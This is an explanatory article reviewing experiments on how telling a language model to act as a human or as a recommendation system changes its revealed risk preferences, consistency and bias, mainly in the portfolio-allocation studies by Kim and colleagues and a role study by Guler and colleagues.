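# Telling an AI Model to Act as a Human or as a Recommendation System: Effects on Its Objectives and Choices

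## Role instructions, objectives and choices: the basic ideas

A large language model is a computer program that replies to text with text. A developer, meaning the programmer or firm that builds a product on such a model, usually gives it a system prompt, which is text that reaches the model before the user's first message and sets its task and conduct. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, describe the system prompt as a standing layer of instructions. It fixes, among other things, the assistant's identity, its tools, the format of its answers and the cases in which it should refuse. Developers tend to write this text once, while the user's message changes with every call. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) likens this arrangement to a static configuration followed by a dynamic input.

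The names for these instructions vary. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, a "system" message comes from OpenAI itself and a "developer" message comes from the outside programmer. According to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), people sometimes still call the programmer's text a system prompt, and this wider usage is more convenient. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's when the two conflict, and the user may not know that the developer's instructions exist.

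The role instruction is the part of a prompt that tells the model what to act as. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python". Anthropic says that even one such sentence affects the model's behavior and tone. An older Anthropic page says that a role can also improve accuracy in work such as legal analysis or financial modeling, and give answers a suitable voice, such as the brevity of a chief financial officer. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists a missing system message among "code smells", which are patterns in code that suggest a problem. Without a system message, answers become generic and harder to control.

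This is practitioners' advice about style, accuracy and control. It doesn't cover what happens when the model has to make a choice with no correct answer, such as how to divide savings between a safe asset and a risky one. A developer could tell the model to act as a human who decides for itself, or as a recommendation system that serves customers. If the model divides the money differently under the two roles, the role may have changed the model's aim, or only how it chooses.

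### Identity, beneficiary and authority

The instructions "act as a human decision maker" and "act as a recommendation system" differ in identity, beneficiary and authority. Identity is who or what the instruction says the model is, here a person or a piece of software. The beneficiary is the person whose interests or tastes the choice should serve. In the prompts for a portfolio experiment in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2024), the human picks what "you like most" and the recommender picks what "the customer likes most". Authority is whether the model makes the decision or only advises someone who does.

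Everyday prompts combine the same things. A sample prompt from Anthropic tells the model to act as an AI career coach named Joe, whose goal is to give career advice to users. This specifies what the model is (an AI coach), whom it serves (the user) and how far its powers go (giving advice). Anyone who wants to know which part affects the model's choices has to separate the parts, although writing such a prompt doesn't require it.

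The parts are separable, as ordinary occupations show.

| The model acts as | Identity | Beneficiary | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person investing their own savings | Human | Itself | Decides |
| A human trustee | Human | Someone else | Decides |
| A human financial adviser | Human | Someone else | Advises |
| A recommendation system for customers | Machine | Someone else | Advises |
| An automated trading program for customers | Machine | Someone else | Decides |

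The private investor and the recommendation system differ in every column. The investor and the trustee differ only in beneficiary, the trustee and the adviser only in authority, and the adviser and the recommendation system only in identity. If a model invests cautiously as a recommendation system and boldly as a private investor, we cannot tell from those two roles alone which of the three differences made it cautious.

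Developers can also change only the model's authority to act, with very small changes of wording. Anthropic warns that a model may only make suggestions when a request begins "can you suggest some changes", whereas it will make the changes when told to "change this function". The beneficiary is harder to identify, because a commercial conversation has several candidates. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic intends for its models, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish between Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. OpenAI observes that a user's goals may not match the developer's. The phrase "our customers" in a prompt therefore introduces two possible beneficiaries, the company and the customer.

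### Three things a role might change

Suppose a model divides 100 points between two assets over many rounds, both when told to act as a human and when told to act as a recommender. The most visible effect of the role would be on a single choice. With the same returns on offer, the model might put 60 points into asset B as a human and 70 as a recommender. That difference alone shows little, because the model may have been close to indifferent, or a harmless rewording of the same role might have changed its choice just as much.

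A role might instead change the consistency of the model's choices, meaning how well they agree with one another. For example, as a recommender the model might choose portfolio X over Y, Y over Z, and X over Z, which fits a single ranking. As a human it might choose X over Y and Y over Z, but Z over X, which no ranking can fit.

A model's apparent objective is the goal or set of trade-offs that best accounts for its choices. If a model nearly always chooses the portfolio with the higher average payoff when told to act as a human, but nearly always chooses the steadier one when told to act as a recommendation system, its apparent objective has changed, even though its choices within each role may be perfectly consistent.

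A role effect is the change that the role instruction causes when all else stays equal. It can appear in any of these without the others. For example, two models can be equally consistent but have opposite objectives, and a single model can keep the same objective under both roles but pursue it less consistently under one of them. Economists have tools to distinguish these cases.

### Revealed preference and the consistency score

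Revealed preference is a method of inferring what a chooser values from what it picks among the options it can afford, without needing it to explain its choices. If a shopper can afford either a basket of fruit or a basket of bread and buys the fruit, we infer that the shopper prefers the fruit.

Investment choices also involve a budget and prices. Suppose a chooser has 8 points to spend on two assets, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. In one round, asset A returns 50 cents per point and asset B returns a dollar per point. A dollar from A then costs 2 points and a dollar from B costs 1, so the prices are (2, 1). In another round, the returns swap and the prices are (1, 2). Each purchase is a pair of numbers, the dollars the chooser gets if A pays and the dollars it gets if B pays.

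Now suppose that the chooser buys (4, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (0, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each time, it spends all 8 points, although the other purchase would have cost only 4. If more money is better than less, no single ranking can account for both choices, because the first implies that (4, 0) is better than (0, 4) and the second implies the reverse.

The consistency score, called the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) and introduced by the economist Sydney Afriat, measures how bad such contradictions are. The calculation multiplies each budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1, and counts a purchase as evidence against a rejected bundle only if the reduced budget would still have covered that bundle. The score is the largest *e* at which no contradiction remains. In the example, *e* = 0.5 reduces the budget from 8 points to 4, exactly the cost of the rejected bundle. The contradiction disappears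 because the rejected bundle is no longer strictly cheaper than the budget. It returns at any larger *e*, so the score is 0.5.

Milder contradictions score higher. A chooser might buy (2.8, 2.4) at prices (2, 1) and (2.4, 2.8) at prices (1, 2). These choices also contradict each other, since the chooser buys more of the more expensive good each time. But the bundle it rejects would have cost 7.6 of its 8 points, so its score is 0.95.

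A chain of purchases can also be contradictory, as when someone chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out all such contradictions. It requires that if a chain of choices ranks one bundle at least as high as another, the chooser never buys the other when the first is strictly cheaper. Afriat proved that a set of choices meets this condition exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function accounts for it. A utility function assigns every bundle a number, and a chooser maximizes it by always taking the affordable bundle with the highest number. A score of 1 therefore means that the choices are consistent with maximizing some such function.

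The weight falls on "some". The following choosers all face the two rounds above.

| What the chooser does | Buys at prices (2, 1) | Buys at prices (1, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only the dearer asset | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0.5 |
| Buys only the cheaper asset | (0, 8) | (8, 0) | 1 |
| Makes the payoff the same either way | (2.67, 2.67) | (2.67, 2.67) | 1 |
| Always buys asset A | (4, 0) | (8, 0) | 1 |

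Buying the cheaper asset gives the highest average payoff, $4, but risks getting nothing. Choosing equal payoffs removes all risk and gives $2.67 for certain. These policies have very different aims, but both score 1. Always buying asset A also scores 1, although it is worse than either policy. At prices (2, 1), it gives an even chance of $4, when the same points could have bought an even chance of $8. Kim and colleagues warn that a perfect score can go together with basic mistakes. So if a model scores 0.99 under both roles, its objective may still have changed completely between them.

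### Risk aversion and the logit choice model

Researchers pick a family of utility functions and estimate which member best fits the choices. When the choices involve money, they usually want to measure risk aversion, the tendency to accept a lower expected return for a less variable outcome. For example, a coin toss that pays $100 or $25 has an average payoff of $62.50. Someone who would rather have $55 for certain is risk averse, because they give up $7.50 on average to avoid the uncertainty.

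A common way to put a number on this, which Kim and colleagues also use, is to value a payoff of *x* dollars at

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\rho}-1}{1-\rho}$$

where ρ (rho) measures the degree of risk aversion. With ρ at 0 only the average counts, and the coin toss is worth $62.50. With ρ at 0.5 it is worth as much as a sure $56.25. With ρ at 1, where the formula becomes the natural logarithm, it is worth $50, and with ρ at 2 only $40. Taking the sure $55 therefore points to a ρ above about 0.6. One choice gives a bound, and many choices with different amounts close in on a value.

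Real choosers do not pick the same thing every time, and neither do language models, which usually draw their words partly at random. The logit choice model allows for this. An option's chance of being chosen rises with its estimated utility:

$$P(i)=\frac{\exp(V_i/s)}{\sum_j \exp(V_j/s)}$$

Here *V* is the utility of an option, the sum runs over all the options on the menu, and *s* is the amount of noise. When *s* is close to 0, the chooser nearly always picks the best option. When *s* is very large, every option is about equally likely. In the standard interpretation, from the economist Daniel McFadden, the chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and takes the one with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that a language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word) by a rule of the same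 form, with internal scores in place of *V* and a setting called temperature in place of *s*. The match is exact for a one-token answer, such as "A" or "B". When a model reasons at length before it answers, the formula approximates the whole process, as it does for people.

The formula also separates a change in aim from a change in noise. Buchanan and Foster use a menu in which portfolio A has an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% with 20%. Suppose, for simplicity, that utility is the return minus half the standard deviation. Then A is worth 0 and B is worth 2, and with *s* at 1 the model picks B 88% of the time. If a new role lowers that to 62%, the noise may have risen from 1 to 4 with the aim unchanged, or the penalty on risk may have risen from 0.5 to 0.65 with the noise unchanged. Both changes produce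 the same result on this menu, so it takes several menus to tell them apart. If B's return is cut to 7%, for example, the noisier model still picks B about 32% of the time, while the more risk-averse one picks it about 1% of the time.

### Why "objective" means a summary of behavior

An apparent objective is a function that fits a model's choices, not a claim about its inner wants. The methods above infer this function from the choices, and it is never unique, because any other function that ranks the same bundles in the same order predicts the same purchases. The choices also cannot show how they came about. A model may put money into the safer asset because its training left it with something like a taste for safety, or because it is writing what a cautious person would plausibly do. The estimate of ρ is the same in both cases if the allocations are the same.

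The apparent objective also differs from the objective that a developer writes into the prompt. An instruction to choose what the customer likes most does not specify what the customer likes. The model has to fill that gap, and it may use the same trade-off between risk and return that it uses when told to please itself. If so, changing the stated objective has not changed the apparent one. Buchanan and Foster similarly define their subject as the default preference a model reveals when its instructions leave the trade-off open. Developers increasingly count on models to deal with such gaps. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, OpenAI asks for good judgment in situations that the instructions do not explicitly address.

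Such a summary is useful if it predicts new choices. A ρ estimated from 25 rounds should predict choices in the next 25, and it should stay about the same when the options are reordered or the question is reworded. Whether language models have preferences stable enough for this is an empirical question. If ρ is stable within each role but differs between the two, we can fairly say that the role changed the model's apparent objective, regardless of what, if anything, changed inside the model.

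## The 2024 portfolio experiment comparing the two roles

Jeongbin Kim, Matthew Kovach, Kyu-Min Lee, Euncheol Shin and Hector Tzavellas published *Learning to Be Homo Economicus* in January 2024. They had run the experiment in late 2023 on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable public model. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model could learn a customer's attitude to risk from past choices and give advice to match. For comparison, they also had GPT-4 give advice with no information about the customer, and make the same investment decisions in the role of a human choosing for themselves.

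GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its numbers are out of date. The comparison is still worth examining closely because it tests both role instructions on the same task and measures the apparent objective under each.

### The task and the prompts

The task is based on an experiment that Choi and colleagues designed for people in 2007. In each of 25 rounds, the chooser divides 100 points between two assets. Only one asset pays out, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The returns per point change from round to round.

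In the original version, people buy the assets at given prices from a fixed budget. Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT divide points instead in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), because early GPT models had trouble keeping to the budget. They also wrote the instruction to act as "a human decision maker", which Kim and colleagues reused for their human role.

| | Human role | Recommender role |
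|---|---|---|
| The model acts as | "a human decision maker" | a "recommendation system for our valuable customers" |
| It uses its "best judgment" to find solutions that | "you like most" | "the customer likes most" |
| It answers | One round at a time, with its earlier answers in the conversation | All 25 rounds in a single reply |

Neither prompt specifies how much risk is right, so GPT-4 had to supply that trade-off itself in both roles.

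The prompts change identity, beneficiary and authority together. The last row of the table shows a fourth difference, which is unrelated to the roles.

### Disappointment aversion

The risk aversion parameter ρ, introduced above, assumes that a chooser weights each outcome by its probability. This is the core of expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. In 1991 the economist Faruk Gul proposed a model that relaxes it. A person who hopes for the better outcome and gets the worse one is disappointed, and may give the worse outcome extra weight in advance for that reason. Kim and colleagues fitted Gul's model to GPT-4's choices. For two equally likely payoffs it is

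$$U=\frac{1}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\max})+\frac{1+\beta}{2+\beta}\,u(x_{\min})$$

where *x*<sub>max</sub> is the larger payoff, *x*<sub>min</sub> the smaller one, and *u* the same function of ρ as before. The new parameter β (beta) measures disappointment aversion. When β is 0, both payoffs get a weight of one half and the model reduces to expected utility. When β is 1, the larger payoff gets a weight of one third and the smaller one two thirds. A negative β means elation seeking, in which the larger payoff gets more than half the weight.

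The two parameters leave different traces in a portfolio. Let *R* be the higher return divided by the lower one. The division of points that maximizes *U* then satisfies

$$\frac{x_{\max}}{x_{\min}}=\left(\frac{R}{1+\beta}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

as long as *R* is greater than 1 + β. If it is smaller, the chooser makes the two payoffs equal and takes no risk at all. So someone with a β of 0.3 ignores any advantage in return below 30%, and starts to gamble only beyond that point. An elation seeker does the opposite and takes a small gamble even when both assets return the same. The other parameter, ρ, governs how fast the payoffs move apart as the advantage grows.

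Because returns differ across the 25 rounds, the experiment can separate two kinds of caution that look alike in any single round. Rounds with nearly equal returns are especially informative about β, and rounds with very unequal returns about ρ.

### What GPT-4 chose in each role

The table gives the averages for both roles and for 1,182 people who did the same kind of task in an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2014). The deviation from expected utility is 0 when the choices fit that theory perfectly.

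| Average | GPT-4 as human | GPT-4 as recommender | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.881 |
| Deviation from expected utility | 0.106 | 0.144 | 3.006 |
| Disappointment aversion (β) | −0.106 | −0.045 | 0.277 |
| Risk aversion (ρ) | 0.590 | 0.645 | 3.259 |

GPT-4's choices were far more orderly than people's in both roles. Converted to weights, the estimates of β imply that GPT-4 gave the better outcome a weight of about 53% when told to act as a human and 51% when told to act as a recommender. The average estimate for people corresponds to a weight of 44%.

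The median ρ for people is 0.615, between the values for the two GPT-4 roles. Their average of 3.259, which would make them about five times as risk averse as GPT-4, is misleading because a few enormous estimates pull it up. If 99 out of 100 people had a ρ of 0.6 and the other had 267, the mean would also be about 3.26. Such values can arise when someone evens out the two payoffs whatever the returns, because the formula can fit this behavior with either an enormous ρ or a large β. In later work, Kim and colleagues discarded estimates above 5.

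A round in which one asset returns 50 cents per point and the other 90 can illustrate the size of the difference between the roles. Kim and colleagues do not give this example. The results come from putting their average parameters, taken over many sessions, into the formula, so they may not match any single session.

| Chooser | Points in the better asset | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as human | 65 | $58 or $18 |
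| GPT-4 as recommender | 60 | $54 or $20 |
| A person with the average β and the median ρ | 49 | $44 or $25 |
| Someone who takes no risk | 36 | $32 either way |
| Someone who looks only at the average payoff | 100 | $90 or nothing |

GPT-4 invested slightly more cautiously for a customer as a recommender than it did for itself as a "human". The customer gives up about a dollar of average payoff for about two dollars more in the bad case. The changes in β and ρ each account for about half of the five-point difference. If the average ρ for people were used instead of the median, the person in the third row would put only 38 points in the better asset and would look almost unwilling to take any risk.

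### Do the roles differ "qualitatively"?

On average, GPT-4's responses in the two roles differed only slightly, and in degree rather than kind, although Kim and colleagues concluded that they differ "qualitatively". In both roles GPT-4 was almost perfectly consistent, slightly elation seeking and moderately risk averse. No parameter changed sign between roles, and the portfolio GPT-4 chose as a recommender was a milder version of the one it chose as a human.

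Their statistical tests do not settle the matter either, because they mainly compare each role with people, and both roles can differ significantly from people without differing from each other. The results also depend on which people are used for comparison. Chen and colleagues gave the task to 347 Americans and estimated that they put a weight of 0.618 on the better outcome, which corresponds to a β of about −0.38. This indicates strong elation seeking, whereas Kim and colleagues' sample showed disappointment aversion on average. Chen and colleagues pooled everyone's choices before estimating, which may explain part of the gap. Still, GPT-4 in its human role was less averse to disappointment than Kim and colleagues' sample and more averse than Chen and colleagues' sample.

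Kim and colleagues write in their introduction that consistency falls when GPT-4 acts as a recommender, but in their results it rises from 0.998 to 1.000. A difference this small means little in either direction, since a score of 0.998 corresponds to contradictions worth 0.2% of the budget.

The more serious problem is the format of the answers. As a human, GPT-4 received one pair of returns at a time and answered before receiving the next. As a recommender, it received all 25 pairs at once and had to produce 25 portfolios in a single reply. Because a language model writes its reply in order, the recommender's later answers could still draw on its earlier ones. But it could also take later pairs into account when answering earlier ones, and apply one rule to the whole table. Any of these differences could have changed its choices under either role.

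Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, measured what this difference does on its own. They kept the human role fixed and had four newer models do the portfolio task in both formats, 100 times each. The average consistency scores were:

| Model | One round at a time | All 25 rounds at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
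| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 |

The format alone reduced consistency in the two small models far more than the change of role did in GPT-4, but it hardly affected the two large models. GPT-4 is closer to the large models in ability, so the format probably had little effect on its consistency. Wang and colleagues scored only consistency in this task, so their results don't show whether the format affected GPT-4's risk aversion.

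Kim and colleagues also tested a condition in which GPT-4, as the recommender, saw a single past choice by a simulated customer. Its average ρ rose from 0.645 to 0.695, an increase of 0.050, which is almost as large as the 0.055 difference between the two roles. The customer's actual risk aversion did not affect the result, so the model had learned nothing about it from that choice. A nearly uninformative addition to the prompt was therefore enough to shift GPT-4's apparent objective.

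Kim and colleagues also used only one wording for each role. Chen and colleagues had shown that wording could change the choices of GPT-3.5, the model before GPT-4, in the same task. They kept the role instruction and budgets the same but changed how they stated the returns, from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit". The consistency score fell from 0.998 to 0.901. The model had reliably bought less of whatever became more expensive with the original wording, but it barely responded to prices with the new one.

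The two prompts differ in format as well as role, so a five-point difference between them is weak evidence of a role effect, though it doesn't rule one out. An experiment that changes only the role would settle the question for any given model.

### The results for GPT-3.5

In a supplement, Kim and colleagues report the same experiment on GPT-3.5. Here the difference between the roles is larger.

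| | GPT-3.5 as human | GPT-3.5 as recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency score, average | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Disappointment aversion (β), average | −0.038 | 0.141 |
| Disappointment aversion (β), median | −0.053 | 0.025 |
| Risk aversion (ρ), average | 0.523 | 0.786 |
| Risk aversion (ρ), median | 0.542 | 0.803 |
| Points in the better asset at returns of 50 and 90 cents | 65 | 50 |

The last row again applies the formula to the averages. As a human, GPT-3.5 would make nearly the same choice as GPT-4, but as a recommender it would put 15 fewer points in the better asset. Disappointment aversion also changes sign, so "qualitatively" suits this model better than the one for which the authors used the word. (Their discussion of these results has the signs the wrong way round: they describe disappointment aversion in the human role and none in the recommender role.)

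The figures for the human role are well supported. Chen and colleagues had independently estimated GPT-3.5's preferences with the same role instruction, and their results convert to a β of about −0.03 and a ρ of 0.51, almost the same apparent objective as in the 2024 experiment.

Across 100 sessions, the standard deviation of the recommender's ρ was 0.283, about seven times as large as in the human role. The gap between the two roles' averages is still too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of the recommender's mean is only about 0.03. The 75th and 95th percentiles of the recommender's ρ are both exactly 1.065, so at least a fifth of the sessions gave the same estimate. The estimates of β have a similar cluster at −0.043. With these two values, the formula gives an almost exactly 50–50 split of the points at nearly any returns.

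The most likely explanation is that GPT-3.5 often ignored the returns when it had to fill in 25 rounds at once, and wrote 50 and 50 for every round. Chen and colleagues suspected a similar habit when their reworded prices confused the model, since even splits are common in writing about how to divide things. The usual checks don't flag an even split, because it has a perfect consistency score and fits expected utility. It looks like the choice of a cautious investor with a ρ near 1. Some of the GPT-3.5 recommender's apparent caution is therefore probably a shortcut, which may be due to the format as much as the role.

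The supplement may also explain the introduction's statement about consistency, because GPT-3.5's score does fall under the recommender role, from 1.000 to 0.989. More than nine in ten sessions still scored at least 0.998, so a few very inconsistent ones must have lowered the average.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both more risk averse as recommenders, and both gave the worse outcome more weight in that role. These results are not independent confirmations, because both models come from one company and were tested with the same pair of prompts and the same difference in format.

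### Learning a customer's tastes from past choices

In the third condition, the focus of the study, the recommender received a table of the customer's earlier investments before it gave advice on new ones. Kim and colleagues simulated 100 customers with known values of β and ρ, showed GPT-4 between 1 and 175 of each customer's choices, and estimated the parameters that its advice implied. They then measured how much the advice changed from one customer to another. In the table below, 1 means that the advice changes one for one with the customer's parameter, and 0 means that it does not vary with the parameter at all.

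| Past choices shown to GPT-4 | Response to the customer's risk aversion | Response to the customer's disappointment aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| 25 | 0.375 | 0.069 |
| 75 | 0.418 | 0.044 |
| 175 | 0.468 | 0.122 |

GPT-4 learned only about half of the difference in customers' risk aversion. Two customers with a ρ of 0.3 and 0.9 would both get advice that fits a ρ of 0.69 after one past choice. After 175 choices, the bolder customer would get advice for 0.60 and the more cautious one for 0.88. The model's advice still shifts both customers towards a middle value of its own, and it shifts the bolder one more. GPT-4 learned hardly anything about disappointment aversion, however many choices it was given.

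It did worse with the choices of real people. Across all 1,182 people, the response to risk aversion was 0.003, but the extreme estimates that distort the human average also distort this figure. In a subset of 323 people that the paper describes as representative, the response to risk aversion was 0.185, and there was no detectable response to disappointment aversion.

GPT-4 sometimes copied a customer's mistakes as well. One person in the data bought more of the more expensive asset in 8 of the 25 rounds. This is a mistake under any attitude to risk, because both assets are equally likely to pay. In one of these rounds, the person could have swapped the amounts of the two assets and had the same two possible payoffs for 18% less money. After seeing this record, GPT-4 recommended the same kind of purchase in 4 of 25 new rounds. A recommender that aims at what the customer "likes most" but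 has only past choices to go by can't easily distinguish preferences from mistakes.

In April 2026, Kim, Kovach and colleagues released a revised version of the study, titled *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*. They repeated the learning test on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They simulated customers ranging from strongly elation seeking to strongly disappointment averse, and compared each model's advice with the portfolio that would suit the customer best.

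Like GPT-4, GPT-5 failed to pick up disappointment aversion. For a fairly typical customer, with a disappointment aversion (β) of 0.1 and a risk aversion (ρ) of 0.45, five past choices were enough to bring its portfolios within 5% of the ideal ones, and 125 choices brought no further gain. The risk aversion implied by its advice moved towards the customer's true value as the number of choices grew, but the disappointment aversion stayed at 0. A small β leaves only a faint trace in the data, because with prices drawn as in this experiment, such a customer fully equalizes the payoffs in only about one round in ten. But three standard statistical learning methods recovered both parameters from the same data, as did Claude Opus 4.1 for most types of customer. Gemini 2.5 improved mainly when the customer was strongly averse to disappointment.

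GPT-5 could also follow a customer's record too literally. In one test, its only evidence was a round in which the customer had spent nearly everything on asset A, when A was much cheaper than B. GPT-5 then put most of the money in A, even in rounds where A was more expensive.

The recommender's apparent objective depends on how much data it has about the customer. Without data, its choices reflect the model's default objective. A long record adds the customer's tastes to that default, in a proportion that varies by model and by parameter. Only the recommender without data is therefore directly comparable to a human role with no stated tastes.

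### Later models

The 2026 version drops the human role because it is about advice, not the model's own choices. When GPT-5 made recommendations without any data about the customer, both parameters came out at zero, which means that it put everything in the asset with the higher average payoff. At returns of 50 and 90 cents, GPT-5 would put 100 points in the better asset, compared with 60 for the GPT-4 recommender and 50 for the GPT-3.5 recommender. The wording of the task differs somewhat, because GPT-5 could handle the original version with prices and a budget of 100 dollars. Even so, the gap between model generations in the same role is many times larger than the gap between the roles in GPT-4.

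GPT-5's choice also weakens the one consistent pattern in the older results. If a recommendation role by itself made models cautious, we would not expect GPT-5 to bet a stranger's whole budget on a coin toss. GPT-5 might have been just as bold in a human role, or less so, but we can't tell from this experiment because it has no human role to compare with.

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose an option for "your annual financial portfolio" and found all of them risk averse. Comparing this result with GPT-5's advice gives only weak evidence that new models are cautious for themselves and bold for customers, the reverse of GPT-4, because the two experiments differ in almost everything besides the role. Buchanan and Foster's models picked from menus of returns and standard deviations, like the one described earlier, and replied with a single letter without reasoning first. Moving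 an option within the menu, or adding one that no one should want, also changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio to another.

More recent evidence on human roles comes from Wang and colleagues, who varied the model's persona as well as the format. Eight personas were defined by gender, age, education or ethnicity and six by occupation, and none was a recommendation system. In the portfolio task and a similar one about sharing money, none of 112 comparisons showed a significant change in consistency. The study also used simple games in which the model decides, for example, how much of $100 to give away, or how many of 100 boxes to open when one hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings. In these games, the persona significantly changed the choices in 100 of 280 comparisons, and occupations did so more often than the other traits. A role can evidently change a model's choices without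 changing its consistency, as in GPT-4's averages. However, the occupational prompts included long lists of job duties, so they changed much more than the name of the role.

Even the finding about consistency may not hold for every role. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert personas such as "biotechnology expert" or "economist" made choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of such tests in general as sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. The direct evidence comparing a human who decides with a system that recommends in this task still comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

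## Being told to be a human or to be an AI

The portfolio experiment changed identity, beneficiary and authority at the same time. The two roles are named for their identities. Identity might matter because a model told to act as a person may reproduce human errors of judgment that a model told to act as a machine may avoid.

### Why a human role might bring human biases with it

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which reflects how people decide, including their mistakes. People keep paying for failing projects because they have already spent so much, favor what they already have, and choose differently when a question describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models acquired such biases along with the language. If so, telling a model to act as a human could steer it towards the way people write when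 they follow a hunch or a feeling, while telling it to act as an AI could steer it towards the analytical prose of reports and software output.

Guler, Cahalane and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Roles*, describe this using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In their account, the role instruction makes a language model's answers resemble the output of one system or the other. They don't suggest that the model itself has two such systems.

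This hypothesis predicts that a model is more biased in a human role than in an AI role, meaning that its choices change more with details that shouldn't matter. For example, a model in a human role might pick the safe option 80% of the time when the outcomes are described as lives saved and 40% when they are described as lives lost, while in an AI role it picks the safe option 60% of the time with either description. The average is the same in both roles, but only the human role has the bias. A difference in averages wouldn't be evidence of bias either, since an AI role might simply make a model more cautious about everything.

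A model told to act as a human should also show the biases that people have and leave out the ones they lack. A model that shows every textbook bias at full strength is closer to a caricature of a person. If the assigned identity causes the difference between the two roles, that difference should remain when the human and the AI have the same expertise and job.

Even then, the model may be treating the human role as a request to predict what people would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model separately whether an action is right, what people would do, and what it would do itself. A human role also doesn't give a model every human failing, since GPT-4 was far more consistent than people when it divided its points as a "human".

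Guler and colleagues tested the hypothesis on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a GPT-4 update that OpenAI released in November 2023. They collected 880 responses between October 3 and November 10 of that year, so the models were two years old when the article came out. They adapted three experiments that other researchers had run on people and set the model's role in the system prompt.

### Rating phishing emails

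A phishing email is meant to trick its reader into giving away personal information or installing harmful software. GPT rated eight emails from 0 to 10 on how likely each was to be a phishing attempt. The emails were addressed to university students and, for example, offered a $50 gift card for a survey or threatened to block the student's course registration. GPT rated each email ten times for every combination of two roles, two temperature settings and two dates, which gave 640 ratings.

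The average rating was 8.76 in the AI role and 7.89 in the student role. The ratings varied much less in the AI role, with a standard deviation of 0.59 compared with 1.95 in the student role. Temperature and date made almost no difference.

Guler and colleagues sorted the emails by whether they offered a gain or threatened a loss, and by how closely they related to the student's situation. The averages below are calculated from their regression coefficients.

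| Average suspicion | AI role | Student role |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that offer a gain | 8.83 | 8.34 |
| Emails that threaten a loss | 8.67 | 7.42 |
| Emails with little connection to the student | 9.11 | 8.74 |
| Emails closely connected to the student | 8.53 | 7.36 |

Both features lowered suspicion more in the student role, as the hypothesis predicts. Goel and colleagues, who designed the emails, found in 2017 that real students were also more vulnerable to threats of loss and to closely related messages.

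We can't separate the effects of the two features, however, because all four loss emails were closely connected to the student and only one of the four gain emails was, an offer of free firewall software. Any estimate of the loss wording's own effect therefore depends on comparing four emails with that one. When the regression holds the connection constant, the loss wording *raises* suspicion, by 0.86 points in the AI role and 0.10 in the student role. By that estimate, framing had a larger effect in the AI role, the opposite of what Guler and colleagues conclude. It is safer to say that some emails, above all the registration threat, fooled the "student" more than others, and that eight emails are too few to establish why.

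The two roles also differ in expertise. The human prompt describes a student who receives many emails each week, while the AI prompt begins "You are an LLM trained for phishing detection" and adds that the LLM analyzes many emails. Guler and colleagues did not include a human security analyst, who might have been as suspicious as the AI, or a general-purpose AI without such training, which might have been as trusting as the student.

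The study also did not show that the AI role was more accurate. Guler and colleagues planned to test how well the ratings distinguished phishing emails from legitimate ones, but all eight emails were phishing. A model that answered 10 to everything would have had a perfect score and a standard deviation of zero. The higher ratings show greater caution, which in a real inbox might also flag the university's genuine messages.

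### Launching a product with a security flaw

In the next experiment, a company is two weeks from launching a shopping platform with a chatbot. According to a security report, there is a remote chance that hackers could read customers' messages and steal their identities. GPT was asked to imagine the decision from the viewpoint of either a shareholder, who would lose money from a delay, or a possible victim of identity theft. It then rated from 1 to 7 how much it agreed with launching on schedule and how guilty it would feel about doing so.

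Lee and colleagues, who ran the original study on people, had found that taking the victim's viewpoint made managers less committed to the launch date. Guler and colleagues collected 80 responses, half from GPT-4 and half from its update. These are the averages that their regressions imply:

| Viewpoint | Launch, human role | Launch, AI role | Guilt, human role | Guilt, AI role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
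| Shareholder | 6.18 | 5.90 | 1.85 | 2.83 |
| Victim | 4.10 | 5.01 | 4.63 | 3.81 |

Changing the viewpoint moved the launch rating by 2.08 points in the human role and 0.89 in the AI role. It moved the guilt rating by 2.78 points in the human role and 0.98 in the AI role.

The article's regression table probably swaps the labels for the two viewpoints, so the table here reverses them. The article codes the shareholder's viewpoint as 1 and the victim's as 0, which would mean that thinking about shareholders made GPT less willing to launch and more guilty. The article's text describes the opposite, which also makes more sense. The correction changes the direction of the effects but not their size. The text also gives guilt ratings of 6 or 7 for the human role with the victim's viewpoint and 5 to 6 with the shareholder's, which are higher than the averages that either coding of the regression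 produces.

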